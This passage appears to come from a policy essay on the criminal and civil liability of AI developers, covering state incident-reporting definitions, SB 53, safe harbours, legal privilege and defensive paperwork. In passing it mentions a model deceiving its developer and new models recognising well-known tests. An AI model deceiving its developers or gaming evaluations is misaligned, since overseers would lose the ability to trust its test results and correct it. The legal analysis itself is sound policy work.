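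The reporting duties are also narrower than they look. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. All three states define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish before an investigation. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

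Arnold and Llerena also point out that a duty to report risk assessments rewards a company for skipping them, unless the law sets a minimum standard for the assessments. SB 53 is open to this criticism because a company that has not assessed its internal use has no summary to send.

### Breach and compliance in a criminal trial

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American civil courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, while compliance is necessary but usually not sufficient to avoid liability. A criminal court would probably be more cautious about inferring negligence from a breach and about holding a defendant liable despite compliance.

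Breach of a statute such as California's SB 53 would be evidence that a developer had departed from ordinary care, but a jury would still have to decide whether the departure was gross and whether it caused the death. Causation would usually be easier to show if the developer had skipped a test it promised to run than if it had filed a report a week late, because the test might have saved the victim. In California, involuntary manslaughter includes killing someone in the course of an unlawful act short of a felony. A prosecutor might argue that a breach of SB 53 is such an act, but the statute provides only civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and the state's courts require the unlawful act itself to be dangerous.

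The value of compliance as evidence of care depends on who wrote the rule. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it wrote and published, so compliance mainly proves that it kept its word. Compliance with the EU code would be better evidence of care, because independent experts drafted it with advice from many people outside the industry. Neither kind of compliance should be a complete defence for a company that knew of a danger the rules did not cover.

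### Safe harbours and privilege

One way to protect testing is a safe harbour, a rule that people who do a specified thing will not be punished. American pilots who unintentionally break a flying rule can report it within ten days to a scheme run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. The Environmental Protection Agency generally does not recommend prosecuting a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it.

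A similar rule for AI could bar prosecutors from using a test result to prove awareness if the company had reported the result promptly and kept the system out of use until it had dealt with the fault. This would remove much of the fear of testing, but it would not protect a company that found a fault and released the system anyway, which is the conduct that most deserves punishment.

A safe harbour for companies that complete a list of approved tests would be a mistake. New models make tests obsolete within months, and they may recognise well-known ones. Companies would run the listed tests and have less reason to devise others.

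Without a safe harbour, companies will seek protection in legal privilege. If lawyers commission the tests, the company can argue that the results are confidential legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Prosecutors can therefore question an engineer in court about seeing the agent set a fatal dose, even if her memo to the lawyers stays secret. Privilege also does not cover advice sought in order to commit a crime.

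The greater harm would be to safety, because a warning that only lawyers may read does not reach the engineer who could repair the fault. A due diligence defence would discourage this secrecy, since a company that wants to prove it took care has to show the jury its tests.

### Defensive paperwork

Criminal liability would produce more documents. Anthropic's August report already runs to 186 pages. Some of the new documents would be useful, but others would be written mainly to impress a jury, like the opinion Pentalpha obtained from a lawyer who did not know the crucial fact. Lawyers would also tell engineers to stop writing that a system is dangerous, even when it is.

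Laws that bind companies to their own promises encourage them to promise little. Anthropic has two safety documents, its older policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin complained that the framework has no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, since a fixed rule may be out of date before the next model is finished. But if breaking a promise could help convict a company's managers, companies would prefer the vaguer document. Legislators should therefore set the minimum duties themselves.

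A jury can discount some of the paperwork by looking for decisions that the tests changed. A company gives something up when it delays a release, closes a network connection or shelves a model, so these decisions are much harder to fake than a risk assessment. A company whose tests have never delayed a release should have to explain what purpose they served.
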